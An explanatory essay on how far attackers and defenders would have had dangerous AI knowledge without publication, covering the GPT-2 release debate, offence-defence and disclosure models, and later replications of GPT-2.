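# Counterfactual possession of dangerous AI knowledge and the effect of publication

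## What counterfactual possession means and where the idea came from

Counterfactual possession is the extent to which an attacker or a defender would have had a piece of knowledge without a given publication. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, introduced the term for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They wanted a structured way to judge whether publishing risky work does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others guard against misuse. They posted the paper in December 2019, after most of a year of public argument over a language model called GPT-2.

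Suppose a team has found a cheap way to fake a person's voice and is deciding whether to publish it. The effect of publishing depends on who would learn the method anyway. If fraudsters would have found it within weeks, withholding the paper protects nobody and deprives banks of a warning. But publishing it would give fraudsters something they could not have got otherwise if nobody outside two or three laboratories would have found the method for years. Most cases probably fall between these two, and some fraudsters may be able to find the method sooner than others.

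It also depends on what the team publishes. An AI release can include the original insight, the code that implements it, and the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and for large models this takes a great deal of computing power. Someone who has the weights can run the model without training it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months.

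### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Its largest version, with 1.5 billion learned numbers or "parameters", could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI released samples, a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a software's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

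OpenAI addressed the counterfactual from the start, writing that it knew some researchers could reproduce the work and release it themselves. It defended the restriction on the narrower grounds that fewer organisations would be able to do so at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences. In May it moved to what it called staged release, publishing a version with 345 million parameters and sharing larger ones with selected partners. It reasoned in part that many actors could already train a model about as good as the 345-million version. When it published the full model in November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and conceded that motivated actors could replicate language models without any release.

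Law professor Rebecca Crootof recounted in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) that some observers appreciated OpenAI's caution, while others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention or proposed that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Hugh Zhang made a more substantial objection in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang wrote that unless some outside force stops the research, others will independently replicate any discovery within years, if not months. Zhang thought the better defence against tools of deception was to make their power widely known, much as people learned to distrust photographs once they had heard of Photoshop. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, argued the opposite and questioned the Photoshop comparison, because fake media had never been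 so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model they built to write entire fake news articles from a headline. Human raters gave propaganda that Grover had rewritten an average trustworthiness score of 2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19 for the human-written originals. The team still argued for releasing the model, because real adversaries could easily afford to build one and defenders needed it for detection. Collecting the data had cost $10,000 and training the largest version $25,000. Grover distinguished its own articles from human-written ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detector.

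Rowan Zellers, the paper's first author, made the point about attackers more strongly in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). Zellers wrote that serious adversaries probably would not use Grover's weights at all, since they have far more money than a university team and could train a larger model themselves.

That claim is in slight tension with the claim about detection. Zellers and colleagues also tested Grover against generators larger than itself, and its accuracy fell to between 71% and 80%, where guessing would score 50%. So richer and more independent attackers gain less from a published Grover, but it is also less able to detect their output. The team released Grover more cautiously than its argument would suggest. It published the smaller versions at once and gave the largest only to research groups that applied, a choice Crootof attributes partly to OpenAI's example. The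 largest version's weights became public several months later.

Other developers reasoned in the same way. The software company Salesforce released a 1.6-billion-parameter model in full. Its *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* justified the release by comparing it to information security research, where defenders need access to the tools they guard against. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that Richard Socher, the company's chief scientist, had first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they were, and took the danger as a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

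### An argument from locksmiths

The belief that attackers already know is much older than computers. Blaze's *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* reprints a passage from an 1853 book by the lock inventor A. C. Hobbs, who defended open discussion of how to pick locks. Hobbs wrote that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". His example was newspaper reports on how London dairymen adulterated their milk. Every milkman already knew the trick, so only the customers learned anything from the reports, though timid people had worried that the reports would teach it.

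Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, had a personal interest in the passage because he had just published a method for working out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Locksmiths were furious. According to Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century, but the people who bought locks had not.

Hobbs's reasoning, which Blaze describes as widely accepted among computer security practitioners, depends on the factual premise that wrongdoers would have the knowledge even if nobody published it. This was true of milkmen because watering milk was part of their trade. It is less obviously true of a political operative or a small-time fraudster who wants a machine that writes convincing text, since neither builds such machines for a living.

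### The definition and the rest of the framework

Shevlane and Dafoe did not dispute the security researchers' conclusion in its own field, but they objected that AI researchers had borrowed it without checking that the same conditions held. To allow that check, they took the idea of an offence–defence balance from international relations, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending, and used it to ask how much a single item of knowledge helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The phrase is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives software as a difficult case, because a tool that finds flaws for a defender may also find them for an attacker.

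Counterfactual possession, the first factor on Shevlane and Dafoe's list, means that an attacker can acquire the knowledge without the publication. This can happen in three ways. The first is independent discovery, which depends on who has the necessary expertise and resources. At one extreme, only people who would never misuse the knowledge could produce it, and at the other, the attackers are themselves among the world's best researchers. Second, attackers can get the knowledge from each other, and if they share freely, one discovery may serve hundreds of them. The third is counterfactual publication, where another group publishes the same knowledge after the first group decides not to. Researchers raised this possibility at a dinner that the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body, held with OpenAI in March 2019. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*,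 by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, reports that participants thought a decision not to publish might only delay similar research by a few months or years. Shevlane and Dafoe list counterfactual publication but think researchers should leave it out of their decisions.

Similar questions apply to defenders. A publication may give them an insight they can use, and its value then depends on how easily they could have found it, or something equally good, themselves. If it only warns them of a danger, its value depends on whether they already knew about it. A warning is valuable when it reveals one of a system's many hidden weaknesses, but redundant when a technology has a single obvious misuse. Using a text generator to produce fake news seems closer to the obvious case, though the quality of the fakes may still have surprised people.

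"They would have had it anyway" is therefore a weaker argument for publishing than it sounds. Publication does less harm if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, but it also does less good if defenders would have had it too. Its effect depends on the difference between the two groups and how long each would have had to wait. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) has since built a mathematical model of this comparison, in which withholding an AI model delays only actors who have no other route to something equivalent.

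The other factors in the framework are these:

- Absorption and application capacity is an actor's ability to find, understand and use what others publish, and together with counterfactual possession it implies that the biggest gains go to people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it (the "Goldilocks zone").
- The defensive benefit grows with the number of additional people who start working on a solution because of the publication.
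- An effective solution may or may not exist, and some attacks may overwhelm any defence.
- A solution can be cheap to spread, as when one company changes the code of its website, or expensive, as when millions of people have to replace their locks.

### Why software flaws may be a poor guide

Software flaws are a favourable case for publication on nearly all of these counts. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so an announcement helps them less. Shevlane and Dafoe think these facts reasonably support disclosure, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare.

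They then go through fields where publication helps defenders less. There was no vaccine for HIV, so research on making a virus that is similarly hard to vaccinate against would give defenders little to work with. Blaze's attack on master keys had no simple and completely effective remedy except to stop using master keys. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because a design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

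They think AI research often resembles these fields more than software security, because AI systems can stand in for people. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited employees' habit of recognising their boss by voice, which is useful and which no company can change quickly. Automatic detection helps only up to a point, because an attacker can train a generator against the detector or use the detector to filter out the fakes it would catch. Grover's developers found that the articles left after such filtering were harder to spot, unless the detector received many of them to train on. A system that recognises synthetic voices would also have to listen in on ordinary calls to be useful. Leibowicz and colleagues had doubts about the analogy too, noting that few security bugs are as widespread and structural as the arrival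 of synthetic video.

The remaining difference is directly relevant to counterfactual possession. Shevlane and Dafoe hold that software flaws are in constant supply and are normally easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make. If so, attackers who would have found a flaw themselves might never have made a discovery, so publishing the discovery gives them more than disclosing the flaw does. This is plausible, but they offer little support for it. Their only citation is an economics working paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find, which does not compare discoveries with software flaws.

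The software half of the comparison has also changed since 2019. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on AI release, argues that as AI drives the cost of searching for flaws towards zero, attackers will find them with or without disclosure. Defenders then have a head start only while they have the newest model and attackers have an older one. This would make counterfactual possession of software flaws even more likely. It would also make such possession depend on decisions about releasing AI models, so the two cases would be less separate than they were when Shevlane and Dafoe compared them.

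### Four claims about AI knowledge

When they turn to counterfactual possession in AI itself, Shevlane and Dafoe make four claims, all of them open to evidence.

They say that much depends on how concentrated knowledge, engineering skill and compute are in the mainstream AI research field. Outsiders have to wait for publications if nearly all of these resources are there, but intelligence agencies and well-funded criminals don't need publications if they also have the resources. The paper contains no measurements of this concentration.

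They also want researchers to consider the whole population of wrongdoers, many of whom have less talent and compute than the most capable attacker. Reasoning from the most capable attacker is, they say, cherry-picking. The debate over text generation often focused on states running disinformation campaigns, and a state may well employ people who can do the research independently. The same objection applies to Zellers's argument about a serious, well-funded adversary.

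They also distinguish recreating code or a model from having the original insight. A range of actors may be able to rebuild a system by following a paper, but very few outside the research community could have come up with the paper's ideas. GPT-2 is an odd test of this distinction because much of the insight behind it was already public. OpenAI called it a direct scale-up of its predecessor, GPT, with over ten times the parameters and over ten times the data. People argued mainly about the weights, and the ease of reproducing those is little evidence of how easily an outsider could arrive at a new idea.

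Their last claim is that a company such as Facebook, which must prepare the defences for its own platform, may be the actor most likely to discover the relevant insight for itself because it employs many AI researchers. If that is right, the main defender learns little from publication, while attackers may learn a good deal. The claim covers only cases where a large technology company does the defending. It does not cover, for example, an accounts clerk who has to recognise a phone call from a fake chief executive without AI researchers to help.

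Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They call their analysis preliminary and non-comprehensive. It deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out the other effects of openness, such as speeding up science, raising living standards and letting outsiders see what laboratories are working on. Publishing a paper could therefore be a net harm to security under their framework and still be worthwhile.

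### Why the counterfactual needs indirect evidence

A research group cannot both publish a paper and withhold it to compare the results. If it publishes, an attacker who uses the method may have learned it from the paper or may have been about to find it independently, and the attack looks the same either way. If it withholds the paper, an attacker who discovers the method in secret has every reason not to reveal it. OpenAI faced this problem at the end of its nine-month experiment, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse but added that it could not be aware of all threats.

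Partial secrecy does not provide a clean comparison either. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, but it also published a technical paper and impressive samples, so everyone who tried to copy the model knew that it could be done and roughly how. Their success cannot show what they would have built if OpenAI had said nothing. In addition, most people who announce a copy are researchers and hobbyists, who may be more skilled than the typical fraudster and less well funded than a state.

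Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. They can find out who has the expertise and the compute, how long others took to reproduce a model, how often separate parties find the same software flaw, how much better people do with a method than without it, and what known attackers used. Formal models help show which of these quantities matter most. Each approach requires some assumption about how the cases people can observe apply to the paper someone is deciding whether to publish.

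## Models of who gains from a publication

Nine years before the dispute over GPT-2 raised much the same problem, *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010), by the political scientists Shapiro and Siegel, asked when a state should release information that terrorists could use. US officials had become more secretive after the attacks of September 2001, usually reasoning that anything that might help a terrorist should stay private. Shapiro and Siegel objected that this reasoning considers only the attackers, when the same information may help engineers, local police or the owner of a chemical plant reduce the danger.

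They distinguish general information, which helps people find weaknesses that nobody has noticed, from target-specific information, which reveals a weakness the government already knows about. The doctoral student Sean Gorman used public data to map the US fibre-optic network and found its choke points. The data were general information, while a government report naming the choke points would be target-specific. In AI, a tool that searches code for flaws resembles general information, while a demonstration that cloned voices get past a particular bank's telephone checks is target-specific.

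### When both sides are still searching

Their model of general information is a search game. The government first decides how much to release. Both sides then search a fixed set of targets in rounds. The terrorists look for something valuable to attack, and the government looks for weaknesses to fix. A release speeds up both searches. The terrorists can keep looking for a better target, but each extra round gives the government more time to find and protect the one they would have attacked. When that risk outweighs the expected benefit of searching further, they attack the best target they have seen.

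*Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2008) gives the formal version, in which the government completely protects any target it finds. If there are M targets and the government examines g of them in each round, the chance that it has missed any given target after t rounds is 1 − gt/M. In the simpler of two variants, the terrorists decide in advance how many rounds to search, choosing t to maximise this chance multiplied by the expected value of the best target they have seen, minus the cost of searching.

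As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 targets, ten worth 10 each to an attacker and the rest worth 1 each, and searching takes no effort.

| Effect of the release | Targets the government examines per round | Targets the terrorists examine per round | Terrorists' best time to attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 5 | 1 | Round 7 | 3.8 |
| Doubles both speeds | 10 | 2 | Round 4 | 3.8 |
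| Triples the government's speed, doubles the terrorists' | 15 | 2 | Round 3 | 2.9 |
| Doubles the government's speed, triples the terrorists' | 10 | 3 | Round 3 | 4.7 |

If a release doubles the speed at which both the government and the terrorists search for targets, the attack comes sooner but the loss barely changes. The loss falls only if the release helps the government's search proportionately more, and it rises if the release helps the terrorists' search more. Shapiro and Siegel's main result for general information is that whether to release it depends on how efficiently each side finds targets relative to the other. If the government is far enough ahead, the terrorists may decide that searching isn't worthwhile.

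Shapiro and Siegel think the government usually has the advantage, because it can draw on universities, companies and independent analysts, while a terrorist cell has only a handful of people. They suggest judging a group's research ability by its size and whether it has a safe haven. The Weather Underground, a small American group of the 1970s, had almost no research ability, whereas al-Qaeda could assign people to research in Afghanistan in the 1990s. The government's advantage may not carry over to AI, where a hostile state may employ capable researchers of its own. The assumption that finding a weakness means fixing it is also optimistic, since it fits a software flaw better than people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

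### When the weakness is already known

The model of target-specific information begins after the search has finished. In its simplest form, the government knows of one weak target and has to decide whether to tell the public. Let k be the chance that the attacker knows of the target, s the chance that an attack succeeds, and L the loss if it does. The expected loss is then k × s × L. Write k0 and s0 for the values if the government keeps quiet, and k1 and s1 for the values if it publishes. L is the same in both cases, so publishing lowers the expected loss when

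k1 × s1 < k0 × s0.

Publishing raises k, which is the effect that people usually worry about. It lowers s if it leads somebody to improve the defences. In the worst case for openness, the attacker is certain to learn of the target, so that k1 = 1, and the condition becomes

k0 > s1 / s0.

The government should therefore publish if the chance that the attacker already knew is greater than the fraction of the danger that would remain afterwards. Suppose an attack on an unimproved target succeeds with probability 0.6:

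- If publication leads to a fix that cuts this to 0.06, the threshold is 0.1. Publishing is better even if there was only a slightly more than one-in-ten chance that the attacker knew.
- If the fix cuts it to 0.3, the threshold is 0.5.
- If the fix cuts it only to 0.54, the threshold is 0.9, and the government would have to be nearly certain that the attacker knew.

This explains why "they know already" matters much more in some disputes than in others. A software patch that reaches most users brings s1 close to zero, so disclosure is justified even if few attackers knew of the flaw. Counterfactual possession matters far more when the remedy is weak. For a voice-cloning method, s might barely change, so the case for publication depends almost entirely on showing that attackers would have had the method anyway.

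The algebra restates Shapiro and Siegel's verbal argument but leaves out political backlash. *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* derives the same threshold with backlash included. Officials who publish a weakness that terrorists then exploit can expect blame, which adds to the harm of a successful attack. If the blame were half as harmful as the attack itself, a threshold of 0.5 would rise to 0.75. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 homeland security officials, mostly in federal, state and local government, and 53% thought such a backlash "very likely". This may explain why 67% said that secrecy had increased, even though 79% said that terrorists knew more about potential targets than in 2000, which in the model is a reason for more openness.

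Nobody can observe k0 directly, so Shapiro and Siegel offer two rough proxies: whether a casual observer would notice the weakness, and whether a directed internet search would reveal it. Anyone can see tank cars of dangerous chemicals passing a few blocks from the US Capitol. But learning that airport swabs miss a certain class of explosive would take substantial research, so Shapiro and Siegel would keep that secret.

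The fall in s also needs explaining, because information strengthens a defence only if somebody acts on it. Private owners often lack the incentive to act, since they would bear only part of the losses from an attack. According to Shapiro and Siegel, American power companies began to take spare transformers seriously only after many articles had drawn attention to the shortage. The companies were responding to public pressure, which a confidential warning might not have produced.

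The calculation becomes harder with several targets. Improving the defenses of one may send the attacker to another that the government values more, so a release that looks good for one target can be bad overall. More importantly for AI research, the model assumes one attacker and one probability that the attacker has the information anyway. A published method may reach thousands of people, and the probability that they would have had it anyway may be close to one for some and close to zero for others.

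### The Goldilocks zone

Shevlane and Dafoe deal with these differences by ranking actors by capability. The least capable gain nothing from a publication because they can't use it, and the most capable gain little because they would have made the discovery themselves. Publication makes the biggest difference to actors in the range between, called the Goldilocks zone. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already included a diagram relating openness about an AI capability to the skill needed to reproduce it.

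The width of the zone depends on the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe describe two limiting cases. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge independently, so the zone extends upwards to include very capable organisations. In the "script kiddie" case, named after hackers who run other people's programs without understanding them, the knowledge takes almost no skill to apply, as with ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw. The zone then extends downwards to include people with little ability.

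An AI publication can contain several kinds of knowledge at once, and they help different groups:

- A strong original insight helps highly capable actors who were not quite able to reach it themselves.
- Code is most useful to less capable actors. A skilled team could write its own from the paper.
- Model weights help people who could not afford the training, so their importance depends on how much compute the training takes.

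This is a reason to be suspicious of arguments that don't distinguish between releasing a paper, its code and its model weights. Zellers's claim about serious adversaries, for instance, concerned only the weights. Publishing a paper while withholding the training code and the full model's weights, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-2, mainly obstructs people who lack money or engineering skill, and does much less to stop a well-funded team that needed only the idea.

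The Goldilocks zone identifies who gains most per person, but the number of such people matters just as much. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) shows how the mix of attackers can reverse the advice on whether to publish. Suppose a dangerous fact is easy to discover. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, they probably know it already or soon will, so sharing it widely helps defenders with little added risk. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publication can be risky because many of them would fail to find even an easy fact on their own.

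### Counting the people who gain

A rough calculation puts these points together. For any group of potential attackers, the number who gain a usable piece of knowledge only because of publication is

added capable attackers = N × a × (1 − p).

N is the size of the group, a is the share able to apply the publication, and p is the share of those able people who would have had the knowledge anyway. The figures below are invented only to illustrate the method.

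| Group | N | a | p | Added capable attackers | Harm per attacker | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Criminal groups | 200 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 57 | 1 | 57 |
| Individuals | 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 50 |

Publication gives the knowledge to 108 attackers who would not otherwise have had it: one state, 57 criminal groups and 50 individuals. The other four states would have had it anyway, so looking only at states can make publication seem to do little harm. Counting all attackers equally is also misleading, because if each state does 100 times as much harm as anyone else, the one added state accounts for almost half of the weighted total. An estimate should therefore consider both how many attackers publication adds and how much harm each does. Even a few added states can outweigh a large number of fraudsters.

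The same calculation applies to defenders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten large technology platforms could all use a publication and nine would have had the knowledge anyway. Publication then adds one informed defender. Suppose also that 40% of 500 security firms and research groups could use it, and a fifth of those would have had the knowledge anyway. Publication then adds another 160. These counts need weights, because one platform may protect hundreds of millions of people. Informing that platform could matter more than informing all 160 smaller defenders.

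An extra attacker usually adds some harm, whereas extra defenders often duplicate one another's work, so it would be wrong simply to subtract one total from the other. Once one defender has built and distributed a good fix, the next hundred may add little. Extra defenders add more when the problem differs from place to place. Commey makes this point about software, where additional maintainers cover programs, languages and organisations that more copies of one defensive team would not reach.

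Having more defenders can also correct a mistaken alarm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, which they thought existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence for safety. Lewis and colleagues recount that this severely limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the organism, their results contradicted the claim about the antitoxins. The secrecy had slowed the laboratories best placed to discover that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed.

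### Possession as a matter of timing

The model so far covers only whether an actor would have had the knowledge without publication, but it also needs to cover when. Many actors would have obtained it eventually, so publication often gives it to them sooner. The harm then depends on how many months the attackers gain and on what defenders would have done in those months.

Commey's model of AI release assumes that each group has a constant chance, at any moment, of obtaining an adequate substitute by some other route, such as building, stealing or downloading one. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still lacks the capability after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release removes that chance, so at date t the group's expected capability is q × e^(−λt) higher than it would have been without release, where q measures how useful the capability is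 to the group.

In one of Commey's examples, attackers would wait an average of five years for a capability without release, and defenders eight months. One year after release, attackers have gained 0.82 units of capability from it and defenders only 0.22, because defenders would mostly have had it by then anyway. The gains also depend on how useful the capability is to each side. In another example, attackers would wait only six months and defenders two years, but the capability is five times as useful for attack as for defence, so attackers still gain slightly more, 0.68 compared with 0.61.

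The weighted totals in the population example also depend on timing. If the values of p in the table are for one year after publication, and each group acquires the knowledge at a constant rate, the totals at other dates would be as follows.

| Time since publication | Hostile states | Criminal groups | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 334 | 59 | 50 |
| One year | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| Two years | 20 | 54 | 50 |

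States are by far the largest concern after three months and the smallest after two years, so the claim that attackers would have had the knowledge anyway means little without a date. Two people who agree on every input could disagree about which attackers matter because they have different time periods in mind.

Withholding a dangerous method helps defenders only if they use the delay to prepare. If attackers would have needed eight months to work out the method, withholding it gives a bank eight months to change how it identifies callers, but a bank that has not heard of the method has no reason to start. Telling selected defenders first is attractive because it can give them a reason to prepare before attackers work out the method.

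In Commey's model, selected defenders benefit from a private window only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before public release. The chance of success therefore depends on how fast each side works as well as on the length of the window. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds with a probability of about 0.11, and an unlimited window would raise this only slightly, to 1/9. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, the probability for a one-year window is roughly 0.70.

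*The Oracle's Gambit* models this race for software flaws in more detail. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. A better AI model speeds up both sides, but the attacker has fewer steps and starts doing damage sooner. With estimated inputs for five real AI models, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 as both sides moved from the weakest to the strongest. It was 0.26 when defenders had the strongest model and attackers were one generation behind. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations before any wider release, the calculation favoured an exclusive period of about 24 weeks.

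That figure deserves caution because the success rates came from a panel of five simulated experts, all run on one language model, and the length of the window depends on an assumed cost of delay. A more basic problem is that the attackers in this game cannot obtain the new model, or an equivalent, until the developer releases it. The game therefore assumes zero counterfactual possession during the window, which makes a head start look as valuable as it could be. Commey allows attackers other routes to the capability, and finds that if a head start is the only benefit of a private window, the best length shrinks towards zero as those routes get faster.

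Selective sharing is also difficult in practice because, as Shapiro and Siegel point out, officials must know which experts can help and what they need. The managers of a US border fingerprint system had never considered that terrorists might deliberately present poor-quality prints, so they did not ask anyone to study the problem. Outside researchers found the weakness and a remedy because the performance data were public. Selective sharing works better when the weakness is already known and it is clear who is responsible for it.

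In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the period between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that this buffer is temporary because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a similar sequence, in which the largest investors in compute encounter dangerous capabilities first and others reach them as efficiency improves.

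Toner suggests using the time before the capability spreads for measures such as helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given level of diffusion. Defenders can take many of these measures without having the dangerous model or knowing how it works. For these, a clear warning would be enough, which weakens the case for publishing technical details to help defenders. Toner concedes that this period may be too short, particularly if several threats arrive together or infrastructure proves very hard to change.

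### Unknown inputs, sharing and later improvements

The formulas are simple, but nobody knows most of their input values. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long sophisticated attackers take to obtain a substitute, how long different defenders take, and how many attackers could act only because of an easy public release. The results are sensitive to the values assumed. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of them when the inputs varied over narrow ranges and in 32.3% when the ranges were wide. Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities.

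The population example has the same problem. Its least certain number is probably the share of individuals able to apply the publication. No survey could reliably distinguish 0.0005 from 0.005, yet the larger figure would raise the number of added individuals from 50 to 500 and make them the dominant group. It is also easy to overestimate p, because people who could find the information may not look for it. Attackers can learn from a publication where to look, even if every fact in it was already available. According to Lewis and colleagues, al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme because of American concern about bioterrorism.

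Sharing among attackers, by contrast, lowers the estimate. The table treats criminal groups as if each acquired the knowledge separately. Sixty groups could use it, and each has a 5% chance of having it without publication. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one group would have it is about 95%. If that group shared it with all the others, publication would add fewer than three capable groups on average instead of 57.

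How much attackers share is therefore one of the most important inputs, and it can't be inferred from their individual abilities. A group that makes money from a method may keep it secret, or sell it as an easy tool to people who could never have used the paper. Commey's model excludes these possibilities because its actors do not learn from one another and acquire substitutes independently. It also excludes common shocks, such as a leak that gives everyone the same weights on the same day.

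The last difficulty is that a publication becomes easier to use after it appears. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper without code or tools often prompts other people to supply them. One objection to OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 was that the model's output was too hard to direct to be of much use to propagandists. Within the year, Grover and Salesforce's model could both generate text to match details such as an article's title. Repeating published information can have a similar effect. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that each new citation of an already public danger makes the technical details slightly easier to find, and it deliberately omits some citations for this reason.

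Such changes raise a, the share of people able to apply the knowledge. But cheaper computing and better tools also help people discover or rebuild things independently, so p may rise too, and the net effect could go either way. Lewis and colleagues recommend considering the hazard that information is likely to pose in future as well as its present hazard. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers judge the whole family of models and methods likely to follow from a paper, because the first version's weaknesses may not last.

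## Case histories of AI models that others reproduced

Using the models in the previous section requires figures for how long people would have waited without a publication. One source is the record of AI models that one group announced and others then rebuilt. These histories are easy to misread because the groups that rebuilt the models started with very different amounts of help. Some knew only that somebody had succeeded, while others had a paper or code that explained how. Anyone who could download the finished model didn't have to rebuild it. OpenAI developed GPT-2, GPT-3 and the reasoning model o1, and disclosed a different amount about each.

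### GPT-2 and the two students from Brown

On 20 August 2019, six months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released one. They were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being difficult to replicate without specialised knowledge.

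They started from the code for Grover, the fake-news generator, and changed it to train on GPT-2's task. They kept most of Grover's hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. OpenAI had not released its dataset, so they assembled a similar one from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They filtered out duplicates, very short documents, Wikipedia and text in other languages. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. According to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation based on 42 interviews, it was generally slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest.

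Reproducing GPT-2 could cost anywhere between $10,000 and $500,000, depending on how long people were willing to wait and how many variations they trained. Gokaslan and Cohen put a single training run at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They trained ten variations, and the first turned out to be the best. The whole project used $500,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that somebody willing to wait more than a month for the training to finish could probably do it for under $10,000. The students' post originally gave the $500,000 figure, but they removed it after a commenter asked whether "you can too" applied only to people with that much money.

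Google had a commercial reason to give the students free computing power, because it wanted researchers to publish work that used its chips and GPT-2 was good advertising for them. The students got access through somebody at Brown who knew the head of Google's programme. Gokaslan thought they could have found the computing power elsewhere, but a fraudster would probably have had to pay for it.

Another student, Connor Leahy, had tried earlier with less success. Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated the largest GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the project had taken around 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money, plus free computing from Google that he valued at about $43,000. He had never used this type of model or chip before. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released with its small model was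 "basically 80% of what you need".

The other 20% mattered. In *Addendum*, Leahy reported that his model was identical to GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead developer, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right, and guessed that he had used too little data and missed some important training settings. The Brown students had avoided this problem by borrowing settings that already worked. Their success therefore depended on Grover's code as well as on OpenAI's paper, so it is weaker evidence than it seems of what people could do with the paper alone.

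Once OpenAI had described GPT-2, withholding the weights kept a comparable model off the internet for only about six months, until two students, Gokaslan and Cohen, released their replication. Their work is weak evidence about whether others would have made the discovery themselves, because rebuilding the model did not require what Shevlane and Dafoe call the original insight.

The copies also made it easier to justify later releases of Grover and GPT-2. Zellers's team cited other publicly available models when it released the largest Grover in September. Grover's code had itself helped the students publish a model. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it wrote that it was continuing with its original plan although larger models had come out since August. But an OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the prevalence of similar models had contributed to the decision.

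Training a model as good as GPT-2 has since become a hobby project. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who puts the cost of the original training at about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's chips. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. The training took about three hours and cost $73. By March contributors to his project had cut the time to two hours. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026), published in September, describes a larger model that one person developed in the evenings. It scored 0.384 on the same tests, compared with GPT-2's 0.257.

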